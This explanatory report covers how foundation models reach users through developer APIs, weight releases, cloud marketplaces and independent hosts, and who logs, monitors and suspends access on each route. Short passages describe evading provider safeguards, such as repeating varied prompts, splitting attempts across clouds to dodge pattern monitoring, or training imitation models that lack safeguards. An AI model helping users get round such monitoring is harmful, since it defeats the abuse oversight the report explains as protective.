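# Distribution channels for foundation models and the disclosure of the main ones

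## What a distribution channel is

A distribution channel is a way for people outside a foundation model's developer to query the model or obtain its weights. A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on a broad range of data and that people adapt to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for nearly the same thing. The developer is the company that builds the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Alibaba.

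A model's weights are the numbers that are set during training and used to calculate its output. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Customers without the weights can use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and receive the answers.

Distribution channels sit between a foundation model and the applications that people build on it, in the supply chain that *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes. That paper launched the Index, a university-led scoring of what AI companies disclose. The supply chain begins with the resources that go into a model: data, computing hardware, energy, labour and code. Anyone who wants to know how people use a model therefore has to look at the channels or the applications.

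### Answering requests and handing out weights

The Index's 2025 criteria recognise two kinds of channel. API providers let users send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, while model distributors release its weights. The criteria appear in full in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of copyright, makes a similar distinction between released models such as Meta's Llama, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, and hosted services, which include chat apps such as ChatGPT and APIs for programmers.

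An API provider is involved in every use of the model, so it can count requests, charge for them, keep records and refuse to answer. A distributor is involved only when someone downloads the weights. Hugging Face, a website where developers post weights, can count a download, but the downloader may then run the model on a private machine for years. According to *OML* (2024), developers who release weights lose direct control over later use and cannot enforce safety constraints.

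One kind of channel can also give rise to the other. A company that downloads a model's weights can sell the model's answers through its own API, or post the weights somewhere else. Stanford CRFM's definition allows for channels that arise without the developer's knowledge. Even a candid developer may therefore be unable to list every channel for a model whose weights are freely available.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a model open-weight if its weights are broadly available, as with Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, and closed otherwise, as with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. These labels don't show how a particular customer gets access to a model. For example, Alibaba releases weights for its Qwen models and also sells access to Qwen through its own cloud service, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), and IBM does much the same with its Granite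 models.

### One hospital's question, four routes

Suppose a doctor at an American hospital wants a model to check whether a new prescription conflicts with the drugs already on a patient's chart. The same question can reach the model in at least four ways, which differ in the companies that handle it. Because the question contains patient data, the hospital must comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which usually requires a special agreement with whichever supplier processes the data.

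The simplest arrangement is an account with the developer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the hospital contracts with Anthropic and pays it at published rates. Anthropic operates the service, possibly on rented machines. It may suspend the account if it reasonably believes that the hospital is breaking Anthropic's usage policy, that the law forbids the service or that the service is under attack. It may also suspend the account if one of its own suppliers cuts it off.

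On this route the developer holds the logs of requests and answers. By default OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain the doctor's question and the model's reply. Under its Services Agreement, OpenAI forbids customers from processing protected health information until they have signed a separate healthcare addendum. For the API, OpenAI (2026) also requires the account to have one of two settings that, with narrow exceptions, keep customers' content out of the abuse logs.

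A hospital that already rents computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, might prefer a cloud marketplace, where customers buy access to models through their cloud account. AWS's marketplace is Amazon Bedrock. The hospital deals with AWS, which adds the charge to its AWS bill. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the model's developer delivers its software to AWS, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot read customers' questions or the logs.

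The developer's rules still apply when customers use its model through Bedrock. AWS screens for breaches of its own terms and the developer's, as its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains, and may suspend a customer that breaks them or fails to answer its enquiries. How much customer content AWS keeps for abuse review depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5.2, it keeps questions and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not pass the content on to Anthropic.

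The hospital may never deal with a model supplier. It might buy a record-keeping program from a software company that sends doctors' questions to a model in the background. Such a company is a downstream provider, one that builds its own product on another company's model. The hospital has a contract with the software company, which has a separate contract with the developer. The developer may charge the software company by usage, while the hospital pays the software company a flat fee per doctor. Each question passes through both companies' systems, and both may log it. If the model is OpenAI's, the software company is OpenAI's customer and has to sign the healthcare addendum.

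A developer can still cut off the hospital's access. OpenAI may ask the software company to suspend an end user's account, and may suspend it itself if the company does not act promptly. Anthropic may suspend the software company's own access if any one of the company's users breaks the rules, so a hospital that had done nothing wrong could lose its program because of another user.

An open-weight model can also reach users through an independent host, which is a company other than the developer that downloads the weights, runs them on machines it owns or rents, and sells access. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* points out that such a host does not buy the developer's service. The hospital contracts with and pays the host. The host decides what to log, subject to that contract and the law, and whether to accept patient data. The developer sees none of the traffic and has no account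 to suspend. The host is still bound by the developer's licence on the weights, and these licences vary widely. Llama 3.1 comes under Meta's own community licence, and DeepSeek-R1 under the short, permissive MIT licence.

The table sets out the usual pattern from the hospital's side.

| Route | Who signs with the hospital | Who bills it | Whose machines run the model | Who holds any logs | Who can suspend the hospital |
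|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Developer | Developer's, owned or rented | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace (Amazon Bedrock) | AWS | AWS | AWS's | AWS | AWS |
| Third party's app | App company | App company | Those of the app company's model supplier | App company and its model supplier | App company; its model supplier, directly or by cutting off the app |
| Independent host | Host | Host | Host's, owned or rented | Host | Host |

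Contracts vary, so a hospital would have to read its own. Even on the direct route, OpenAI's agreement allows for a reseller that collects the fees. The cloud row is the least reliable guide, because AWS customers can buy Claude in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares Bedrock with a newer service of that name. Customers pay through AWS for both. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the service, sets the usage limits and acts as data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf. On Bedrock, AWS does all three. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS also accept Anthropic's commercial terms in addition to AWS's.

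Google Cloud likewise has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic's arrangement for patient data covers the versions that Anthropic manages, but not Bedrock or the version that Google manages. A hospital that uses either of those has to rely on the cloud company for its safeguards.

The distribution channel can affect where a customer's data is kept even when the same retention rule applies on every platform. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be retained for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic holds the retained data if the customer uses the direct API or Claude Platform on AWS. The data stays in AWS's environment if the customer uses Bedrock, and in Google's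 if the customer uses Google Cloud's Agent Platform. An investigator who knew only that the hospital used Claude and paid AWS would not know whether to ask Anthropic or AWS for the records.

### Naming, ranking and measuring

A developer can disclose its channels at three levels of detail, by naming them, ranking them, or reporting how much use each one gets. The Index asks for the top five channels and, separately, for the amount of use in each.

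A list of a model's distribution channels identifies the companies involved. A hospital can use it to look up the terms on each channel, and an investigator can use it to see which companies might hold records. But the list doesn't show scale, so a marketplace that carries half of a model's traffic looks the same as one that carries a thousandth of it.

Stanford CRFM lets developers rank their most important channels by any reasonable measure, including queries, downloads, users and revenue, provided they explain which one they used. The choice can change the order. For example, a free chat app might rank first by number of users, but a cloud marketplace might rank first by revenue. Developers may also rank API providers by queries and distributors of model weights by downloads. This is reasonable, but it leaves no way to compare the two groups, because one download can lead to millions of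 queries or to none.

Only volumes show how much a model's users depend on a particular channel. In the sample answer Stanford CRFM gives as guidance, channel A handles 50 million queries in a month and channels B and C handle 10 million each, so A carries about 71% of the three channels' traffic. A would also rank first if it handled 24 million queries and the others 23 million each, but losing it would then affect about a third of the traffic.

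Rough figures can still be useful. The Index asks for one significant figure, so "50 million" could mean anything from 45 to 55 million and "10 million" anything from 9.5 to 15 million. Channel A's share would then be between 60% and 74%, still clearly more than half. A more serious limitation is that these shares cover only the listed channels. Calculating a channel's share of all use also requires the total, including use through smaller channels and through hosts the developer doesn't know about. A query is also a rough unit, since a one-line question and a request with a long medical file attached each count as one.

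A developer can report only what it can know, so the Index also includes a question about which channels give the developer usage data, meaning records of how people use the model. A cloud company might withhold every prompt but still report monthly totals to the developer, so a developer without access to content may still be able to count usage. With an independent host, the developer may have neither prompts nor totals.

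### Who the disclosure is for

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, expect policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors to use what companies disclose. These groups fall into three audiences: the public, regulators and investors.

The public here includes the hospital, its patients, journalists and outside researchers. They depend on what companies publish. A customer choosing between routes may need only the name and terms of each, but a researcher estimating how widely people use a model needs the volume of use through each one.

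Regulators may be able to confidentially obtain figures that a company would not publish, and they can question the channels as well as the developer. Questioning the channels matters most for open-weight models. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, looking at distribution channels can help track the impact of open models whose developers are poorly placed to track it.

For investors, the natural measure of a channel is revenue. The important facts are how much of a developer's revenue depends on a single reseller and how much of each customer's payment that reseller keeps as a channel fee. A channel that handles a very large number of free queries could matter a great deal to a regulator but contribute little to a developer's sales.

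## 2019 to 2022: developers sell access through their own API and chat app

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no API or app for outsiders to use the model, so it had to decide whether to publish the weights. By the end of 2022, it was selling access to a much larger model, GPT-3, through its own API and had opened a free chat app, ChatGPT. It did not publish the weights of the models behind either.

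### GPT-2: weights in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles and spam. It therefore released only a small version, which MIT Technology Review estimated was about 8% of the full model's size.

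In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing successively larger versions and leaving time after each to see how people used it. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Selected research groups got the larger versions early. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies. Another, at Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, and OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

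Staging the release delayed access but gave OpenAI no control over a version once it was out. In November, the company reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding is weak evidence because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI saw none of their requests. OpenAI also could not stop others from using the technique, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. The Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that model size was an imprecise safeguard, since the smaller versions were generally worse at both harmless and harmful tasks.

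### GPT-3: an API and a licence

In June 2020 OpenAI launched an API for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and kept the weights private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, and the second was that the models were so large that few organisations other than big companies could have run them. The third, and the only one about safety, was that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily because it could change who had access after the launch.

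OpenAI first offered access to GPT-3 through a private beta, for which developers had to apply. By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI dropped the waitlist for developers in supported countries that November.

A second channel opened within months. On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) said that the licence covered Microsoft's products and services and that API customers would keep their access, which they did. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that only access to the code behind the model was exclusive. Microsoft could build the model itself into its products, while other companies could only send requests to it. OpenAI's API also ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but OpenAI decided who could use the API and for what.

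### How a direct API supports oversight

For example, to use OpenAI's API, the software company that sells the hospital its record-keeping program opens an account and creates an API key, a secret code that its program attaches to every request. The key identifies the software company to OpenAI, but does not by itself identify the doctor who typed the question. OpenAI now tracks usage by key and lets customers set separate limits for separate projects.

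The company must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November 2026. They ban spam, fraud and weapons development, among many other things, and require human review before software takes high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine. So a program could warn the doctor about a drug conflict, but it could not change prescriptions unless a person checked the changes first.

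Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send in a given period, which restricts how much spam one account can produce before anyone notices. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says rate limits also help customers control their spending.

Logs let OpenAI review what a customer did. Since March 2023, OpenAI has kept them for up to 30 days by default. In the same set of changes, described in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the company stopped training its models on API customers' data unless they opted in. Besides customers' text, the logs can contain the results of classifiers, programs that label text as, for example, harassment or hate speech. Classifiers help OpenAI identify suspicious customers without having staff read everything. If OpenAI concludes that a customer has broken the rules, it can withdraw access, and the customer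 can appeal to the company.

By March 2022 OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not expected. Its early safeguards concentrated on political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but later found in a pilot study that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI could not have learned this from GPT-2, because it could not observe that model's users. However, the figure of hundreds is OpenAI's own, and readers can't judge from it how well the monitoring worked without an estimate of how many misusers the company missed.

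Running the API doesn't guarantee that the developer sees its customers' content either. OpenAI has two settings that keep content out of its abuse logs, and customers who use one of them are themselves responsible for their users' compliance. Under the stricter setting, Zero Data Retention, automated systems have checked each exchange separately. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that this can miss someone who probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads a harmful project over several accounts.

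OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but cannot read the text. The exception is for severe risks, when OpenAI can, after giving written notice, withdraw a customer's retention settings for particular models. Its staff may then read exchanges that classifiers flag.

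### Reviewing applications before launch

In the API's first two years, OpenAI also vetted what its customers built. A company could experiment with GPT-3, but it needed approval before taking an application live. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook on GPT-3, an application counted as live once it served more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues. A developer that launched without approval could lose its API key immediately.

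Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI was most wary of programs that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Its guidelines ruled out tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, for example. Approved developers had to add safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or a human check on the output, according to an OpenAI post about early GPT-3 apps.

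OpenAI ended this system in two steps in late 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies*. From 25 October, developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer. From 9 November, they no longer had to register them. OpenAI told developers in a notice that it expected monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively, with less friction at the start. A forum user quoted the notice in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

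An OpenAI spokesperson gave further reasons in TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* (March 2023). The spokesperson said the company had approved the overwhelming majority of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. TechCrunch also pointed to a commercial motive, because automation would let OpenAI admit more customers while it was under pressure to make a profit.

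The high approval rate may mean that the review caught little, or that it discouraged people with bad plans from applying. A better argument for the change is that reviewers judged an idea described on a form, whereas monitoring covers what the finished application does. But monitoring can detect misuse only after it has begun.

OpenAI no longer requires ordinary business customers to show it their products before launch. In 2026 it still requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and its *Changelog* lists models trained for cybersecurity work that customers must apply to use.

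### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the company stopped registering applications. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview that would help the company find problems it didn't yet know about. ChatGPT was an open-ended chatbot, roughly the kind of product OpenAI had discouraged its API customers from building. Shevlane had noted that OpenAI wanted to avoid chatbots that would talk about anything, though it would probably have accepted one limited to mathematics.

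On the API, another company usually stands between OpenAI and the person asking the question. Quizlet, a study service with more than 60 million students in 2023, was a single API customer. OpenAI could suspend Quizlet, but Quizlet knew its students and decided what its tutor would discuss. ChatGPT's users have accounts with OpenAI, so OpenAI can warn or suspend one person without cutting off everyone else. But it loses the help of a company that knows its users and has narrowed the product to one purpose.

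The chat app also comes with OpenAI's own system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's messages, whereas API customers can write their own. Shevlane describes how a developer could get GPT-3 to stick to mathematics by placing a few sample questions and answers before the user's question, including a question about an American election and a refusal to answer it. In March 2023 OpenAI put the model used in ChatGPT on the API too, so the same model could behave differently on the two channels. A researcher who tests a model through the API therefore cannot assume that the results apply to the app.

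Safety settings differ for the same reason. At launch, ChatGPT used an automated filter to warn about or block certain kinds of unsafe content. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some harmful text and block some harmless text, and users could report its mistakes. Protecting children requires knowing which users are children. In its own app, OpenAI can attach age-related settings to a user's account, and it promises in its current policies to build safeguards suited to younger users. Companies that build apps on the API have to apply such protections to their own users. For example, OpenAI's rules forbid these companies from exposing minors to sexual or violent role-play.

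ChatGPT conversations also had their own retention rules. In 2023, OpenAI let users turn off their chat history but still stored those chats for 30 days in case it suspected abuse, The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly*.

### The case for structured access

Before ChatGPT's release, Shevlane treated the GPT-3 API as an early example of a general approach he called structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on machines that users don't control and offers them a limited way to use it. He starts from the fact that a model's weights are both a tool and information that people can copy and change. Publishing the weights gives people both, while an API lets them use the tool without the information they would need to make a modified copy.

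The alternative, publishing only some of the information, does not separate good uses from bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released in 2019 without the last piece of code needed to produce any text, because they worried about offensive replies. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. Published information also spreads beyond its first recipients, and the developer cannot take it back.

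Structured access relies on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or making their own. Keeping the weights private prevents most of this, but a user could still collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them, which is one reason to cap the number of queries. OpenAI's current rules forbid customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for them. The ban protects OpenAI's business, but the company justifies it on safety grounds, because an imitation may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

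Critics can object that structured access concentrates power in the developer, which decides what people may do with an important technology and has a commercial interest in that decision. Shevlane accepts that developers gain this power but replies that governments or independent bodies could set standards for access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children.

He also doubts that open release would spread power as widely as its supporters think. It lets each user run the model but gives them no say in how anyone else runs it. The benefits may go mostly to those who are already powerful, since an employer can use AI to monitor staff but an employee can't use the same system to monitor the employer. This is a fair point about collective control, but it leaves out that the developer cannot cut off users of an open model. The proposed outside governance was also not in place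 when OpenAI vetted GPT-3 applications. OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the cases and enforced its own decisions.

Researchers complain that they cannot examine a model's inner workings if they can only query it. Shevlane suggests, for example, that a researcher could send the developer a program to analyse the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to share what they learned about how to reproduce the model.

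How well this works depends on the developer's willingness to grant access. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme and started with very few of them. By 2022 researchers could sign up for the ordinary API and apply for subsidised credits, which helped those who only needed to send queries. OpenAI's current rules allow research and model evaluation but prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards. An outside researcher who wants to test whether the safeguards can be broken therefore needs the company's agreement. Shevlane's proposal that governments require a minimum level of access for researchers would address this in a way that a better interface alone would not.

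The argument assumes that a developer that keeps the weights also runs the channel, but the Microsoft licence shows that another company can run it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, but Microsoft could put the model into its own products, and neither company announced that OpenAI would monitor or approve those uses. The developer also doesn't run the channel when a cloud company such as AWS resells its model and screens for abuse itself, and it has even less control when an independent host runs published weights.

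Shevlane's own proposals allow someone other than the developer to operate the channel. Because small developers may be unable to afford the infrastructure, he suggests a shared platform that would host many organisations' models, with experts deciding who may use what. Control then depends on whether the operator enforces suitable rules, and outsiders need to know who the operator is. OpenAI has recently tried to keep track of who operates the channels for its own models. Since November 2026 it has required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to them. This seems to include routers, which pass each request to one of several models. Companies that only build a feature on a model do not need approval.

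## 2023 to 2026: cloud companies resell the models

In 2022, a company that wanted to use GPT-3 usually opened an account with OpenAI. By late 2026, it could buy access to OpenAI's leading models from Microsoft or Amazon, and to Anthropic's from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, on the same bill as its servers and storage. These cloud companies often run the model, check requests for misuse and suspend customers, as OpenAI does on its own API. How much of this they do varies by model and cloud.

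### Why firms buy through a cloud account

Most large organisations already have a contract with a cloud company, and using it saves them the work of taking on a new supplier. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what businesses told the company in 2026: each new supplier that handles their data requires them to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Microsoft argues that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, not the quality of the model. Microsoft has a service to sell, but its account fits what Anthropic's customers described.

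Many organisations have also promised to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company. Suppose the hospital has committed to spend $1 million a year with AWS but needs only $900,000 of computing. If it has to pay the full million anyway, it can use $100,000 worth of a model through AWS at no extra cost. Buying the same amount from the developer would add $100,000 to its spending. Eligible customers can count OpenAI's coding agent Codex on Bedrock towards their AWS commitments, according to OpenAI (2026). Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Claude on Microsoft's service can count towards Azure commitments. List prices can be the same through either channel. For example, AWS charges the same for Claude Platform on AWS as Anthropic does for its own API.

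Data location matters too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in April 2026 that customers choose AWS partly because they want models to run near their other applications and data. Some customers also need to keep data within a particular territory. Microsoft offers "data zones" for OpenAI's models that keep processing within the United States or the European Union, but for Claude it offers only global processing or a US zone.

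InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow the use of Claude through Microsoft's service because of how it handled data. One anonymous post can't show how common such refusals are, but it illustrates that a model can be sold through a channel some customers can't use.

A reseller can sometimes reach government customers that the developer's own service on the same cloud cannot, because those customers need a particular security approval. FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for cloud services, and the Defense Department has its own grades, such as IL4 and IL5, for sensitive but unclassified data. Anthropic directs customers who need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 to Amazon's Bedrock instead of its own Claude Platform on AWS.

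### From one reseller to three

Microsoft licensed GPT-3 in 2020. In November 2021 it announced Azure OpenAI Service, which sold invited customers access to OpenAI's models. It made the service generally available in January 2023, although customers still had to apply.

Amazon announced Bedrock in April 2023 and made it generally available that September. Unlike Microsoft, which had started with one developer's models, Amazon offered its own models alongside those of several other developers, including Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Stability AI. Google added generative models to Vertex AI, its existing machine-learning platform, made them generally available in June 2023, and added Claude in March 2024. Google now calls the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through a wider service called Microsoft Foundry.

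For most of this period, Microsoft was the only large cloud company that could resell OpenAI's closed models. Anthropic's models were available on AWS and Google Cloud. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft added Claude to Foundry (Microsoft, 2025), which put Claude on all three clouds. Microsoft advertised Azure as the only cloud to offer both Claude and OpenAI's leading GPT models.

It held that position for just over five months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud (Microsoft 2026). Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI must still release its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through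 2030, up to a cap, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud when it and Microsoft amended their agreement, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Under the new terms, Microsoft officially permitted OpenAI to provide all its services on both clouds.

The next day, AWS began offering OpenAI's leading models on Bedrock in a limited preview. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5, then its best model, among those it was launching, but a day later Jassy told Amazon's investors that AWS had added GPT-5.4 and that GPT-5.5 was coming soon. The models were generally available by June, according to AWS's *OpenAI on Amazon Bedrock*. By October, Bedrock carried both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, according to *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*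 (Haranas, 2026).

AWS and OpenAI also built a service together, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task over many steps, using other software. The service combines OpenAI's models, the software that runs OpenAI's Codex coding agent, and AWS's system for running agents. Both the agent and the model run inside AWS.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) says that each agent has its own AWS identity and permissions and logs every action. If the hospital used such an agent to reconcile prescriptions, its administrators could limit which records the agent opened and check what it had done. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* indicates that the service was still in preview in November 2026.

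### Who runs the model and who can read the prompts

The developer's role varies between clouds, and between models on the same cloud. The table lists the main arrangements, as described in the companies' documentation from the second half of 2026. The Google row covers the version of Claude that Google manages.

| Model and cloud | Who runs the model | Who screens for misuse | Can the developer see prompts? | Whose usage rules apply |
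|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | No | Microsoft's |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, in flagged cases | Anthropic's |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No | AWS's and Anthropic's |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google | For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers must agree to sharing | Google's and Anthropic's |

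In March 2025, Microsoft promised in *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* that it hosted all the models on its own servers, with no connection to the models' developers while they ran. This no longer applies to every model, but it still applies to OpenAI's. They have no contact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, and OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts.

According to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service on Foundry even when the model runs on Azure's machines. Customers can choose a version hosted on Azure or one hosted on Anthropic's own infrastructure. For the Azure version, Anthropic keeps retained prompts and answers on Azure, including any that its safety systems flag for its staff to review. It stores usage figures, billing data and safety classifier scores on its own systems.

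The Azure version offers only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so a customer who wants Claude Fable 5.2 has to use Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft shares customers' contact details and usage volume with Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore measure how much its models are used through Foundry, though all payments go through Microsoft.

AWS changed its privacy rules for Bedrock several times in 2026. At the beginning of June, AWS did not store customers' prompts or answers for abuse detection, and no person reviewed them, but it could give developers the results from its classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, AWS required customers who wanted to use it to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days. By October, AWS was storing the data itself and had ruled out sharing it with developers.

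Google's position is harder to establish. In August 2026 Google Cloud required customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. According to Anthropic's retention page, the retained data is stored in Google's environment. Both could be correct if Anthropic examines data that Google stores, but neither company states this explicitly. A hospital would need a written answer about who stores and who can see the data before it put patients' details into a prompt.

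### Screening for misuse

In 2023 Microsoft stored Azure OpenAI customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, and its employees reviewed flagged material, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023). Customers who objected had to apply for an exemption.

Microsoft now relies more on automation. Its software looks for signs of repeated abuse and selects a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. Other AI models usually review the sample first, and Microsoft employees examine it if necessary. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees are based there. Approved customers can still avoid storage and human review, but automated checks may continue. If the checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

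Google also begins with automated classifiers. If they detect suspicious activity, Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days and have employees assess them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, while customers on the standard terms have to request an exemption.

Google's "Advanced AI" category includes every version of Claude Fable and Mythos. Google logs all prompts and answers for models in this category for up to 30 days. Someone with authority to bind the customer must accept a separate safety addendum before a project can use these models.

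AWS varies its screening by model. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, stores it for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. It keeps all traffic for Claude Fable. Eligible customers can get exemptions from either rule, but the exemption for the Claude models is temporary.

Anthropic introduced the 30-day requirement for much the same reason that OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing. Checking each request separately can miss a pattern across requests. For example, a user might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that the model will answer one. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion as larger examples.

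This is a good argument for keeping records, but separate channels weaken it. Someone could split the attempts among Bedrock, Google and Anthropic's API, and each company would see only part of the pattern unless they shared what they found. Classifier results like those AWS said it might share could alert Anthropic to a rise in suspicious requests, but would not include what people had written.

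The 30-day rule was unpopular with regulated businesses, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search it for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords or keys. They send any warnings straight to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned equivalent controls for direct customers and those on all three clouds, and expected to make them widely available in the autumn.

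The new system could help a bank discover that a thief is using its account or that an employee is misusing a model. It offers less protection if the bank's own management is responsible, because the warning goes to the bank itself. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible customers, which may reduce that risk, but the published description does not cover what happens if a customer ignores a warning.

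### Whose rules apply and who acts

A customer who buys Claude on Bedrock gets a single bill, from AWS, but also accepts a contract with Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller, and the attached terms require customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer its reasonable questions about their use. Anthropic may suspend a customer who breaks the rules.

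Anthropic's terms do not explain how it would carry out a suspension on machines that AWS controls, but those of another developer on Bedrock, the video-analysis company Twelve Labs, let it require AWS to suspend a customer. The arrangement is different for some open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, which AWS itself sells on Bedrock and for which the customer accepts the licence on the weights.

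In practice, AWS is best placed to notice a violation on Bedrock, and it can question and suspend customers itself. Google may contact the customer first, then suspend access if the problem continues or is severe. On Foundry, Microsoft does this for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic reviews flagged content for Claude.

If the hospital uses a record-keeping program built by another company, AWS would email that company, which holds the account. Under AWS's rules, the software company is responsible for what its users enter and what the model produces. As on OpenAI's API, the software company may be the only one that knows which doctor sent a particular request.

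The software company may also have the only records. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* recommends that customers log their activity for at least 30 days so that they can investigate misuse. AWS keeps no content for abuse review from models such as Claude Opus 4.8. If the software company didn't keep logs either, an investigator might have no way to reconstruct what happened.

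### The same model can behave differently

Customers cannot know exactly what a cloud company is selling from the model's name alone. Microsoft runs its own content filters on prompts to OpenAI's models and on their answers, and customers can adjust how strict the filters are. These filters are separate from the refusals a model learned in training, so Microsoft might block a prompt that the same model would answer on OpenAI's API.

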